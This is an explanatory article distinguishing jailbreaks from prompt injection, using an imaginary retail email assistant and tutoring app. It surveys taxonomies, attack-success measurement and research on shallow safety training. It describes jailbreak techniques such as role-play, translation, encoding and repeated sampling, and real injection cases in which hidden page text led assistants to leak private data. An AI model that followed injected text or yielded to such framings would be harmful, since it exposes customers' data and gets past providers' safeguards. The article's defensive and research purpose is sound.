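# Jailbreaks and prompt injection: what each subverts, and why jailbreaks carry over between deployments of the same base model

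## How a deployed language model is put together

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are attacks on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and on products built with them. A jailbreak is an input, normally from the user, that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. A prompt injection is untrusted text, such as a line in an email, that an application follows as if it were a genuine instruction. An attack that works on one product may also work on another, and how likely that is depends on what the two have in common. Products often have a lot in common because thousands of companies build on models trained by a few.

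Two imaginary companies rent the same language model over the internet from the same provider, rather than training their own. One is a retailer whose assistant reads its customer-service inbox, looks up orders and replies to customers. The other runs a tutoring app that helps school pupils with mathematics.

### Pretraining, post-training and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the output is complete. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a set of numbers for every token, called the token's representation, using that token and all the ones before it (Angell, Brinkmann and He, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict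 Transferability*, 2025). The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's final representation.

The provider begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. To improve the predictions, the provider adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result, called the base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has had no training in answering questions or refusing requests.

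Post-training turns the pretrained network into an assistant. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the network to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. All of these methods use a fixed conversation format, the chat template, which labels the user's text and the assistant's.

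Models learn to refuse in safety training, the part of post-training in which the provider trains the model to decline requests for dangerous or abusive help. Some providers publish their thinking about which requests a model should decline. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, sets out the values Anthropic wants them to have.

Safety training has to limit both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) note in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, that training a model to follow instructions can make it more likely to comply with malicious ones, while safety training often makes it refuse harmless ones. Training produces a tendency to refuse certain requests, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic. A refusal is a sequence of tokens like any other, so the wording of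 a request can raise or lower the probability of a refusal.

### What surrounds the model

A deployment is a model in use together with everything the operator puts around it. The operator is the company that builds the application, here the retailer or the tutoring firm. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. In its prompt, the retailer covers the returns policy and forbids the model to disclose one customer's details to another. The tutoring firm tells the model to give hints and never the final answer. Guo and colleagues use almost the same set-up as a test, in which the instructions contain the secret answer to a maths problem and the user tries to extract it.

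The user's messages come next. The user is the pupil in the tutoring app and a member of the retailer's staff in the email assistant. The staff member might ask the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. The customers who wrote those complaints are not users, and their words reach the assistant through a tool.

A tool is a program that the model can call. OpenAI (2025) describes how models use tools in its Model Spec, a public account of how it wants its models to behave. A message from OpenAI or the operator lists the tools and explains how to call them. The model writes a message to one of them, the application runs the program and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. Some calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse. Applications may also look up documents, such as a page of the returns policy,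 and paste them into the conversation.

Permissions and safety classifiers are outside the model. Permissions are limits enforced by ordinary code. For example, if the assistant's account cannot refund more than £50, nothing written in an email can raise that limit. Safety classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. The provider may run one across all its customers' traffic, and an operator may add its own. Classifiers make mistakes too, but an attacker has to get past both them and the model's refusals.

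The two products compare as follows.

| Part | Email assistant | Tutoring app |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, from pretraining and post-training | Same | Same |
| Conversation format | Same | Same |
| Provider's own rules and classifier | Same | Same |
| System prompt | Returns policy, customer privacy | Hints only, never the answer |
| User | Retailer's staff | Pupil |
| Text from outsiders | Customers' emails | None |
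| Tools | Mailbox search, order look-up, refunds, sending mail | Calculator |
| Permissions | Whole inbox, refunds up to £50 | Nothing beyond the conversation |
| Operator's own classifier | None | Blocks content unsuitable for children |

### One stream of text and an order of authority

All this text reaches the model as one continuous stream of tokens. When the email assistant answers a complaint, the stream contains the provider's and the retailer's instructions, the staff member's request, the model's own call to the mailbox tool and the customer's email. The software inserts special markers, called role tags, to show where each part begins and whose it is. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what the tags should convey. A user tag marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own output,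 and a tool tag marks material the model should take into account but never obey. Models that reason before they answer have another tag for the reasoning.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the set of role labels. The retailer therefore cannot add a "customer" label and expect the model to treat it properly. Every deployment of the model uses the same few labels.

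The labels also carry rank. The instruction hierarchy is the rule for which instruction wins when two conflict, an idea that Wallace and colleagues introduced in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Guo and colleagues give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. System messages here are OpenAI's own and "developer" means the operator, so the retailer's system prompt would go into the developer message. They also state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then:

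Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role may narrow the range of responses that the roles above it allow, but the model should ignore an instruction that none of those responses could satisfy. If a higher role tells the model to give hints and withhold the final answer, the model should grant a pupil's request for hints in Spanish but refuse a demand for the answer, since no response can both contain the answer and withhold it.

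The Model Spec divides authority into more levels. Root rules, mostly prohibitions, are at the top, and not even OpenAI's system messages can override them. The system, developer and user levels come next, followed by guidelines, which can be overridden by context alone. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some to them. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

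Giving tool output no authority is different from ranking it last. Suppose a customer's email asks the assistant to send a copy of the order history to a second address, and the retailer's instructions do not mention copies. Nothing conflicts with the request, so under Guo and colleagues' rule the model should follow it. Under the Model Spec, the model should ignore it unless the retailer or its staff have said that customers may ask for such things. They probably have, because an email assistant is meant to act on customers' requests. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an email that is plain information in one context but in another amounts to an instruction to share project details that the system prompt has told the model to keep inside the organisation.

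The model learns the hierarchy in post-training, much as it learns to refuse. *The Instruction Hierarchy* found that training on examples worked far better than listing the priorities in a system message. Guo and colleagues later gave OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini an extra round of reinforcement learning against an attacker model that kept generating new conflicting instructions. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

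### How closely two deployments are related

"The same model" can mean several things, and evidence about one kind of relation does not automatically hold for another. There are four degrees, from closest to most distant:

- Identical weights, different surroundings. The email assistant and the tutoring app stand in this relation.
- One base model, different post-training. GPT-5-Mini and the version that Guo and colleagues trained further are an example. So are two companies' separate adaptations of one base model that anyone can download.
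- Separate pretraining runs on the same data. Here the networks have no weights in common, only the text they learned from. Different sizes of model within one release come closest in practice, though providers seldom publish enough about their data to confirm it.
- Different model families, with different makers, data and training methods. Angell and colleagues studied 20 models from three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

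Models from different families and developers may be more alike than their names suggest if one (the student) was trained to imitate the answers of the other (the teacher), a process called distillation. Angell and colleagues studied three pairs of models from different families, including a Qwen model trained on a Llama model's answers to harmless instructions. They found that distillation made the internal representations of student and teacher more similar.

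### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well an attack works, on the original deployment or another, as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge marks as having produced the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count harmful requests rather than individual attempts, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per request. Changing the judge or the number of tries can change the rate greatly, even with the same attack and model.

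In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the responses with three judges. One attack translated requests into languages that are scarce in training data. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

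Which judge is more lenient can depend on the attack. The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack 62.7% but gave an attack based on fictional scenarios zero, while the language-model judge gave the fictional-scenario attack 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual responses, so they could not say how often each judge was wrong.

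Chouldechova and colleagues work out how a judge's errors affect a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it marks as successes. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rate is 46% for one system, where the judge recognises 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures, and 60% for the other, where those figures are 90% and 30%. The email assistant and the tutoring app produce quite different prose, so a judge could easily err in different ways on each.

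Repeated tries matter because the model's output is partly random. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance and 392 tries give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the study and found that its own attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had only one.

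Repeating a request can work as an attack by itself. Nguyen and colleagues gave a version of Llama 2 50 harmful requests in their plain wording, and in the main benchmark none of the three judges counted any as a success. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, the language-model judge counted half the requests as successes. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may refuse more consistently, but repeating a request raises the chance of success against any model whose chance of complying is above zero.

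Angell and colleagues sample ten responses to each jailbreak prompt and have a judge score every response from 0 to 1. They call the mean score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. The two can differ widely. A prompt with a 15% chance of working on each try has about an 80% chance of working at least once in ten tries, so a tester who reports 15% for the tutoring app and another who reports 80% for the email assistant may have measured the same weakness.

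## What a jailbreak subverts and what a prompt injection subverts

Someone has to decide which behaviour to forbid before a judge can mark an attempt as a success. For jailbreaks, the provider has usually done this in safety training. For example, the model should not explain how to make a nerve agent, whoever asks. A prompt injection may not involve any behaviour that is forbidden regardless of who asks. Forwarding an email is routine when the retailer's staff request it, but it is a data breach when the request comes from a stranger's message.

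### Willison's definitions

The software developer Simon Willison distinguished the two attacks in a March 2024 post in the series *Prompt injection* (2025). He kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications built on language models. These attacks work by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. He defines jailbreaking as the class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into the models themselves. If nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text, he writes, the attack is not prompt injection.

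Someone who rents a bare model, writes no system prompt and talks the model into giving bomb-making instructions has therefore jailbroken it without injecting anything. The examples that gave prompt injection its name show the opposite, injection without a jailbreak. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published prompts that told OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate whatever text followed. The text was an order to ignore the translation task and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 did so. The output broke no safety rule, but it was not the translation the developer wanted.

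A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot that someone had built to answer questions from the manual for one of Willison's programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a gerbil. The search step had retrieved a passage of release notes containing a sample prompt that asked for a witty gerbil, and the model had followed that prompt.

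Jailbreaks instead exploit weaknesses in safety training. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two groups by the weakness they exploit. The first weakness is competing objectives. The provider trained the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the attacker sets one aim against the other, for instance by asking the model to play a character who never refuses. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the request takes a form that the model understands but that safety training did not cover. For example, one of the attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark translated the request into a language with little training data.

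### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website builds each query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a command. If the input contains the punctuation that ends a piece of text, the database treats whatever comes next as part of the command, so a visitor can type a "username" that deletes a table.

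Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and passes the visitor's input separately. Whatever the input contains, the database treats it as a value and never as a command.

In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that implementing the idea on the current architecture was extremely difficult, if not impossible.

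The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since argued that the comparison with SQL injection does harm. In December 2025 David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two problems are alike and so expect the same kind of fix. David C explains that none is available because a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whereas a database engine processes commands and values differently, which lets a programmer enforce the separation. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, tries to add a distinction that the technology does not have.

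David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", an old name for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can do. A system that could not tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

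Willison and the NCSC disagree less than the title suggests. Both trace the problem to joining trusted and untrusted text, and Willison had given up on the SQL-style fix more than two years earlier. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, agrees. In its 2026 list for language-model applications, it notes that prompt injection has no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, according to a summary by the software company Respan (2026). The learned distinction still helps, as Guo and colleagues' results with GPT-5-Mini showed, but it is less reliable than a parameterised query, which works every time.

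### Four attacks on the email assistant

The retailer's email assistant can be the target of jailbreaks, prompt injections, and some attacks that are hard to classify as either. In the four attacks below, the staff member is a legitimate user and the outsider is anyone who can send the retailer an email.

| Attack | Attacker | Who suffers | Rule broken | Defences that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
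| A user obtains content that the provider trained the model to refuse | Staff member | People against whom someone uses the content | The provider's | Safety training, the provider's classifier, closing accounts |
| A user gets round the retailer's topic rule | Staff member | The retailer, slightly | The retailer's | Training in the instruction hierarchy, a filter of the retailer's own |
| An email makes the assistant forward private mail | Outsider | The retailer and its other customers | The retailer's privacy rule, and the rule that tool output has no authority | Permissions, human approval, training in the hierarchy |
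| An email draws out content that the provider trained the model to refuse | Outsider | The retailer, its staff, or people against whom someone uses the content | The provider's content rule, and the rule that tool output has no authority | Safety training and classifiers, as well as training in the hierarchy and limits on replies |

A staff member asks how to make a dangerous substance, and the model refuses. The staff member rewrites the request as a scene in a novel and gets an answer. The harm is in the text the staff member reads, and the assistant has used no tools, so limits on refunds or outgoing mail make no difference. The attack works against the model's weights, which the tutoring app shares, and doesn't depend on anything specific to the retailer.

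In 2024 Willison thought the most common risk from jailbreaks was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that depended on a jailbreak. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all its customers. Anthropic said in a statement that it understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison quotes the statement in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* (2026).

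It was not clear that a jailbreak had taken place, because an attack is a jailbreak only if it breaks a rule, and the dispute was over what the rule should be. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said testers had given Fable 5 insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it, and the testers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended".

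**The retailer's topic rule.** Suppose the retailer's system prompt also restricts the assistant to customer service, and a staff member persuades it to write a cover letter for a job with a competitor. The provider has no objection to cover letters, so safety training and the provider's classifier will let the letter through, as they should. The retailer has to rely on the model having been trained to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, or add a filter that blocks anything unrelated to orders and returns.

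**Forwarding private mail.** An outsider sends what looks like a complaint. Further down, the email tells the assistant to find recent messages from other customers and forward them to an address that the outsider controls. The attack then runs as follows:

1. A staff member asks the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints.
2. The model calls the mailbox tool, and the application adds the emails to the token stream, marked as tool output.
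3. The model should treat that text as information. If it takes the outsider's sentence for an instruction instead, the most probable next tokens are a search of the mailbox and then a call to the tool that sends mail.
4. The application checks its permissions. The assistant's account may read the whole inbox and may send mail, so both calls go through.

The model never has a reason to refuse on safety grounds. The retailer installed the assistant to run searches and forward messages, and if a staff member had asked it to forward the same messages to a colleague, it would have been right to obey. The text of the tool call contains nothing dangerous; only its origin and the destination address are wrong. Training a model to decline requests about weapons or abuse teaches it very little about recognizing either problem.

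Willison makes the same point about products marketed as prompt injection detectors. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a sentimental story written to extract a napalm recipe but let through a plain request to send the latest sales figures to a stranger.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on real products, including several cases Willison collected in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"* (2024). In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT use add-on plugins to fetch a user's latest email, summarise it and send out the summary in a web address. Later that year Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor hid white text on a white web page. When a user asked the writing tool Writer to summarise the page, the hidden text made the tool display an image whose address contained extracts from the user's private documents.

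Writer at first replied that it did not consider this a security issue, though the leak appeared to be closed within two weeks. When researchers found a similar leak in Amazon's business assistant, Amazon stopped the assistant from outputting any links. OpenAI added a check that an image was safe to load. Amazon and OpenAI both changed the software around the model, where the stolen data was getting out.

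The retailer can do the same. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads a customer's email, it could see only that customer's orders and write only to the address on the account. The model might still follow the outsider's instruction, but the application would reject any calls outside those limits.

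Meta's security team published a looser version, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under the rule, until developers can reliably detect injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. If it only drafted replies for staff to approve, it could no longer communicate externally on its own. Willison welcomed the rule but noted that it allows an agent to both read untrusted text and change things, a combination that may do damage even without access to private data.

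Training in the instruction hierarchy also lowers the chance that each email succeeds, but outsiders can send as many emails as they like. Even at a 1% chance per email, one is likely to succeed eventually, which is why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

**Forbidden content by email.** An outsider emails the retailer's assistant a disguised request to reply with content that the provider trained the model to refuse to produce. The attack works only if the model accepts the email as a source of instructions and then fails to refuse. The outsider may want the content, in which case the retailer has given a stranger free access to the model, or may want to hurt the retailer, for example by getting the assistant to send abuse to a customer from the company's own address. Restricting replies to the address on the account would stop the abuse from reaching another customer,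 but an outsider with an account could still collect the forbidden content.

The tutoring app uses the same model weights, so it has the same tendencies to refuse and to follow instructions in tool output. The two email attacks are still impossible there because the app reads no text from outsiders and its only tool is a calculator. A jailbreak requires only a model and a way to talk to it, but stealing private mail also requires access to a mailbox and permission to send email.

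### Rival classifications

Security teams use classifications published by OWASP, NIST and MITRE (a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government). The three classifications divide these attacks differently.

OWASP classes jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Under *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications, a prompt injection vulnerability exists when a prompt changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This definition does not require trusted text, so all four attacks on the email assistant count as prompt injection. According to OWASP, developers can reduce injections through the system prompt and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The 2026 edition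 appears to keep the broad scope, since the news site TechFeed lists direct and indirect jailbreaks among the main risks under the entry.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* first classifies attacks by the attacker's position. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. NIST calls the attack direct prompt injection if the user's instructions are appended to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack intended to get round restrictions on the model's outputs. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through material that the system reads, is a separate category. This is an improvement on the previous edition, which Willison criticised in January 2024 for treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. But NIST still uses these terms inconsistently, because its section on defences recommends safety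 training, which protects against jailbreaks, as a way to reduce direct prompt injection.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, gives the two attacks separate identifiers, although the security company Pillar Security has written that ATLAS, like OWASP, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *LLM Prompt Injection* covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. *LLM Jailbreak* covers getting round a model's safety behaviour or guardrails, which can be done without any prompt by modifying the weights. The two entries overlap somewhat, because *Direct*, the entry for injections by a user, includes misusing the model to generate harmful content. *Indirect* covers prompts that arrive through a separate channel such as a website or database, sometimes to attack an unwitting user.

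The most exact definition comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ, and sends the model the two joined together. The attacker has an injected task, with an instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ, and can change only the application's data. The attack A is a function that produces the altered data:

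x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The attack succeeds if the application, given sᵗ joined to x̃, accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. The simplest version of A appends the injected task to the original data, and more elaborate versions add text meant to make the model switch tasks.

In the forwarded-mail example, sᵗ is the request to deal with the complaints, together with the retailer's own instructions, xᵗ is the morning's emails, and sᵉ is the order to forward messages. The definition does not mention harm or safety rules, so it covers both an order to forward mail and an order to produce forbidden content. It excludes the jailbreak by a staff member, because that person supplies an instruction and alters no data. Read literally, it also excludes a case where the assistant answers every complaint properly and forwards the mail as well, because the assistant has not accomplished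 the injected task "instead of" the target task. A careful attacker would prefer this outcome, because the staff would notice nothing.

The classifications label the four attacks as follows.

| | Forbidden content for a user | Topic rule | Forwarded mail | Forbidden content by email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection | Both |
| OWASP, 2025 | Injection, jailbreak type | Injection | Injection | Injection, jailbreak type |
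| NIST | Jailbreak and direct injection | Direct injection, arguably jailbreak | Indirect injection | Indirect injection |
| MITRE | Jailbreak and direct injection | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Indirect injection and jailbreak |
| Liu and colleagues | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Injection | Injection |

All five agree only on the forwarded mail.

Sander Schulhoff, who founded the training site Learn Prompting and ran an early public competition in attacking language models, has changed his view of the two terms. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he recalls that he used to think of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the subset in which a chatbot broke a company's terms of service. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the paper on the competition, so he followed what seemed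 to be the consensus.

Schulhoff changed his mind after an argument on X. Goodside had presented an attack that used invisible text, and the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was a prompt injection. Willison explained how he distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, and Greshake drew a diagram of the distinction. Schulhoff now defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms.

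Schulhoff goes further than Willison and says that a jailbreak involves no developer instructions. That cannot be right for products in use. His own example of a jailbreak is a prompt for ChatGPT, which runs with instructions from OpenAI, and the staff member who disguises a request as a novel is also using an assistant with a system prompt. Willison's test has a similar limit. Joining text to a trusted prompt is necessary for an injection, but the retailer's software does this with every message from its staff, so joining alone cannot distinguish an injection from a jailbreak. The distinction has to rest on which rule the attacker breaks.

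### Where the distinction strains

The cover letter is an injection by Willison's test, because the staff member's message overrides a trusted prompt. But it differs from the translation examples of 2022, where the user's text was material to translate and had no authority. A staff member's messages to the email assistant are instructions, and the model should follow them unless they conflict with the retailer's. Unlike the outsider, the staff member had some authority and exceeded it.

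In other ways the cover letter resembles a jailbreak, because someone argues a model out of a rule, perhaps with the same role-play that would work on a safety rule. The only difference is where the rule is stored, and providers sometimes store their own content rules in a prompt too. Willison's example is ChatGPT's image generator in 2023. Its leaked instructions told the model not to imitate any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. A user who got around that rule overrode a prompt to defeat a provider's safeguard, so the attack was both a jailbreak and an injection.

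The cover letter is least misleadingly described as a legitimate user's breach of the instruction hierarchy. Counting it as a jailbreak would add failures that endanger nobody to a measure of safety. Grouping it with the forwarded mail would suggest that the same defences work for both, but limiting the assistant's permissions would not stop it writing letters.

When an emailed request gets a model to produce forbidden content, both labels are accurate. "Injection" describes how the request reached the model, and "jailbreak" describes the rule that the answer broke. Real Python, a site for programmers, also notes that content planted by an attacker can carry a jailbreak. NIST's definitions require a jailbreak to come from the primary user, so both labels can't apply to this case. Under MITRE's definitions, an analyst may record both techniques for one incident.

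### Merging or separating the categories

The retailer's security team could list jailbreaks and prompt injections together or separately. Pillar Security grants that a single category makes some sense because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted inputs, and that it keeps a taxonomy simple. It also ensures that someone is responsible for handling forbidden content by email. But a single category makes it harder to choose protection. Pillar Security notes that vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether they mean jailbreaks, injections by users or injections by third parties. The retailer could buy a filter that stops staff from obtaining recipes for explosives but doesn't stop a prompt injection from exposing its customers' mail.

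Merged test results are also hard to interpret. Suppose emails asking for forbidden content succeed against two assistants at the same rate, 2%. One treats instructions in emails as commands 10% of the time, and then complies with 20% of the forbidden ones (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). The other treats every emailed instruction as a command but refuses 98% of forbidden requests. If it also follows every emailed instruction to forward mail, anyone who sends one can get the contents of the inbox. Only a separate test with a harmless instruction would reveal the difference between the two assistants.

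The same problem affects incident counts. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. Respan reports that prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone, but stayed first because practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the score. The project's leaders think heavy investment in defence keeps the count low. They may be right, but a total that includes jailbreaks could not show which of the two attacks the defences were preventing.

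Merging the two terms can also make people take prompt injection less seriously. Willison found that some developers treated it as only a matter of censorship and dismissed it because they wanted models without safety filters. Meta's guide to responsible use, published in December 2023, mentioned prompt injection once and described it as an attempt to circumvent content restrictions. A developer who relied on that description would have looked for offensive output and might never have checked who could make the application send mail.

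Keeping two lists can leave gaps, and the most likely one is an email that asks for forbidden content. The provider tests whether users can jailbreak the model in conversation, the retailer tests whether emails can trigger its tools, and neither puts a forbidden request in an email. Jailbreaks and injections also share methods. NIST notes that many techniques work for several of an attacker's aims, and Willison points out that automated searches for jailbreaks can also find text that defeats an AI model set up to detect injections. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used the same general search methods against 12 published defences, some for jailbreaks and some for injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Ye and colleagues trace both kinds of attack to one flaw in how models recognise who is speaking. If the retailer's jailbreak specialists find a new way to disguise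 a request in the chat window, the people who protect the inbox need to try it in an email.

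## Evidence from inside models: why refusals and role boundaries fail

A method that works both in the chat window and in the inbox probably exploits a weakness in the model itself. Researchers first inferred such weaknesses from which attacks succeeded. Later they also looked for them in activations, the numbers the model uses to represent each token. Outsiders can read activations only if they have the model's weights, so most of this work uses fairly small models that anyone can download.

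### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, by which NIST now sorts hand-written jailbreaks. According to the paper, an attacker exploiting competing objectives can use the model's training to predict ordinary text as well as its training to follow instructions. For example, the attacker can ask for an answer that begins by agreeing. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text people who have just agreed to something seldom refuse in the next sentence. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text, including encoded text, than safety training does.

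They tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when asked to start with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when asked to start with a plain greeting, so the content of the opening mattered. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but only 3% on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that model could not decode them.

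Claude v1.3 also showed that training against a known attack can have only a narrow benefit. It refused every request in the public role-play attacks, one of which worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. It even refused a harmless request presented the same way. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from how providers train models and every new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They could not inspect GPT-4 or Claude, so they present both explanations as hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

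*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests why the safety training of reasoning models might generalise badly. In the training examples, chat-template markers and words such as "exploit" often appear with a particular response, and a model learns these cues more easily than the meaning of a request. Once it gets the examples right by relying on these cues, little training error remains to make it learn the meaning. A model that relied on the word "exploit" might refuse a pupil's harmless history question that contained the word and answer a harmful request that avoided it. The mathematical part of this argument is a heuristic analysis of a much simpler model.

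### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Safety training may also affect only part of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. They gave each pair 330 harmful requests together with harmful answers, and measured at every position k in the answer how far the two models' predictions differed:

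Dₖ = Σₜ Pₖ(t) × log(Pₖ(t) / Qₖ(t))

Here Pₖ(t) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token t, and Qₖ(t) is the probability that the base model gives to it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, when the safety-trained models predicted nearly the same continuation as the base models.

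A second experiment shows why changing an answer's opening can look like a complete fix. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with an apology and the beginning of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. The Gemma base model went from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the opening words likely. Conversely, when the researchers started the safety-trained models' answers with longer and longer portions of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

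Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once those reliably open with a refusal, it almost never gets to practise stopping after it has started to comply. Two later papers, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), analyse training mathematically and find that the signal that changes the weights is concentrated on the early tokens.

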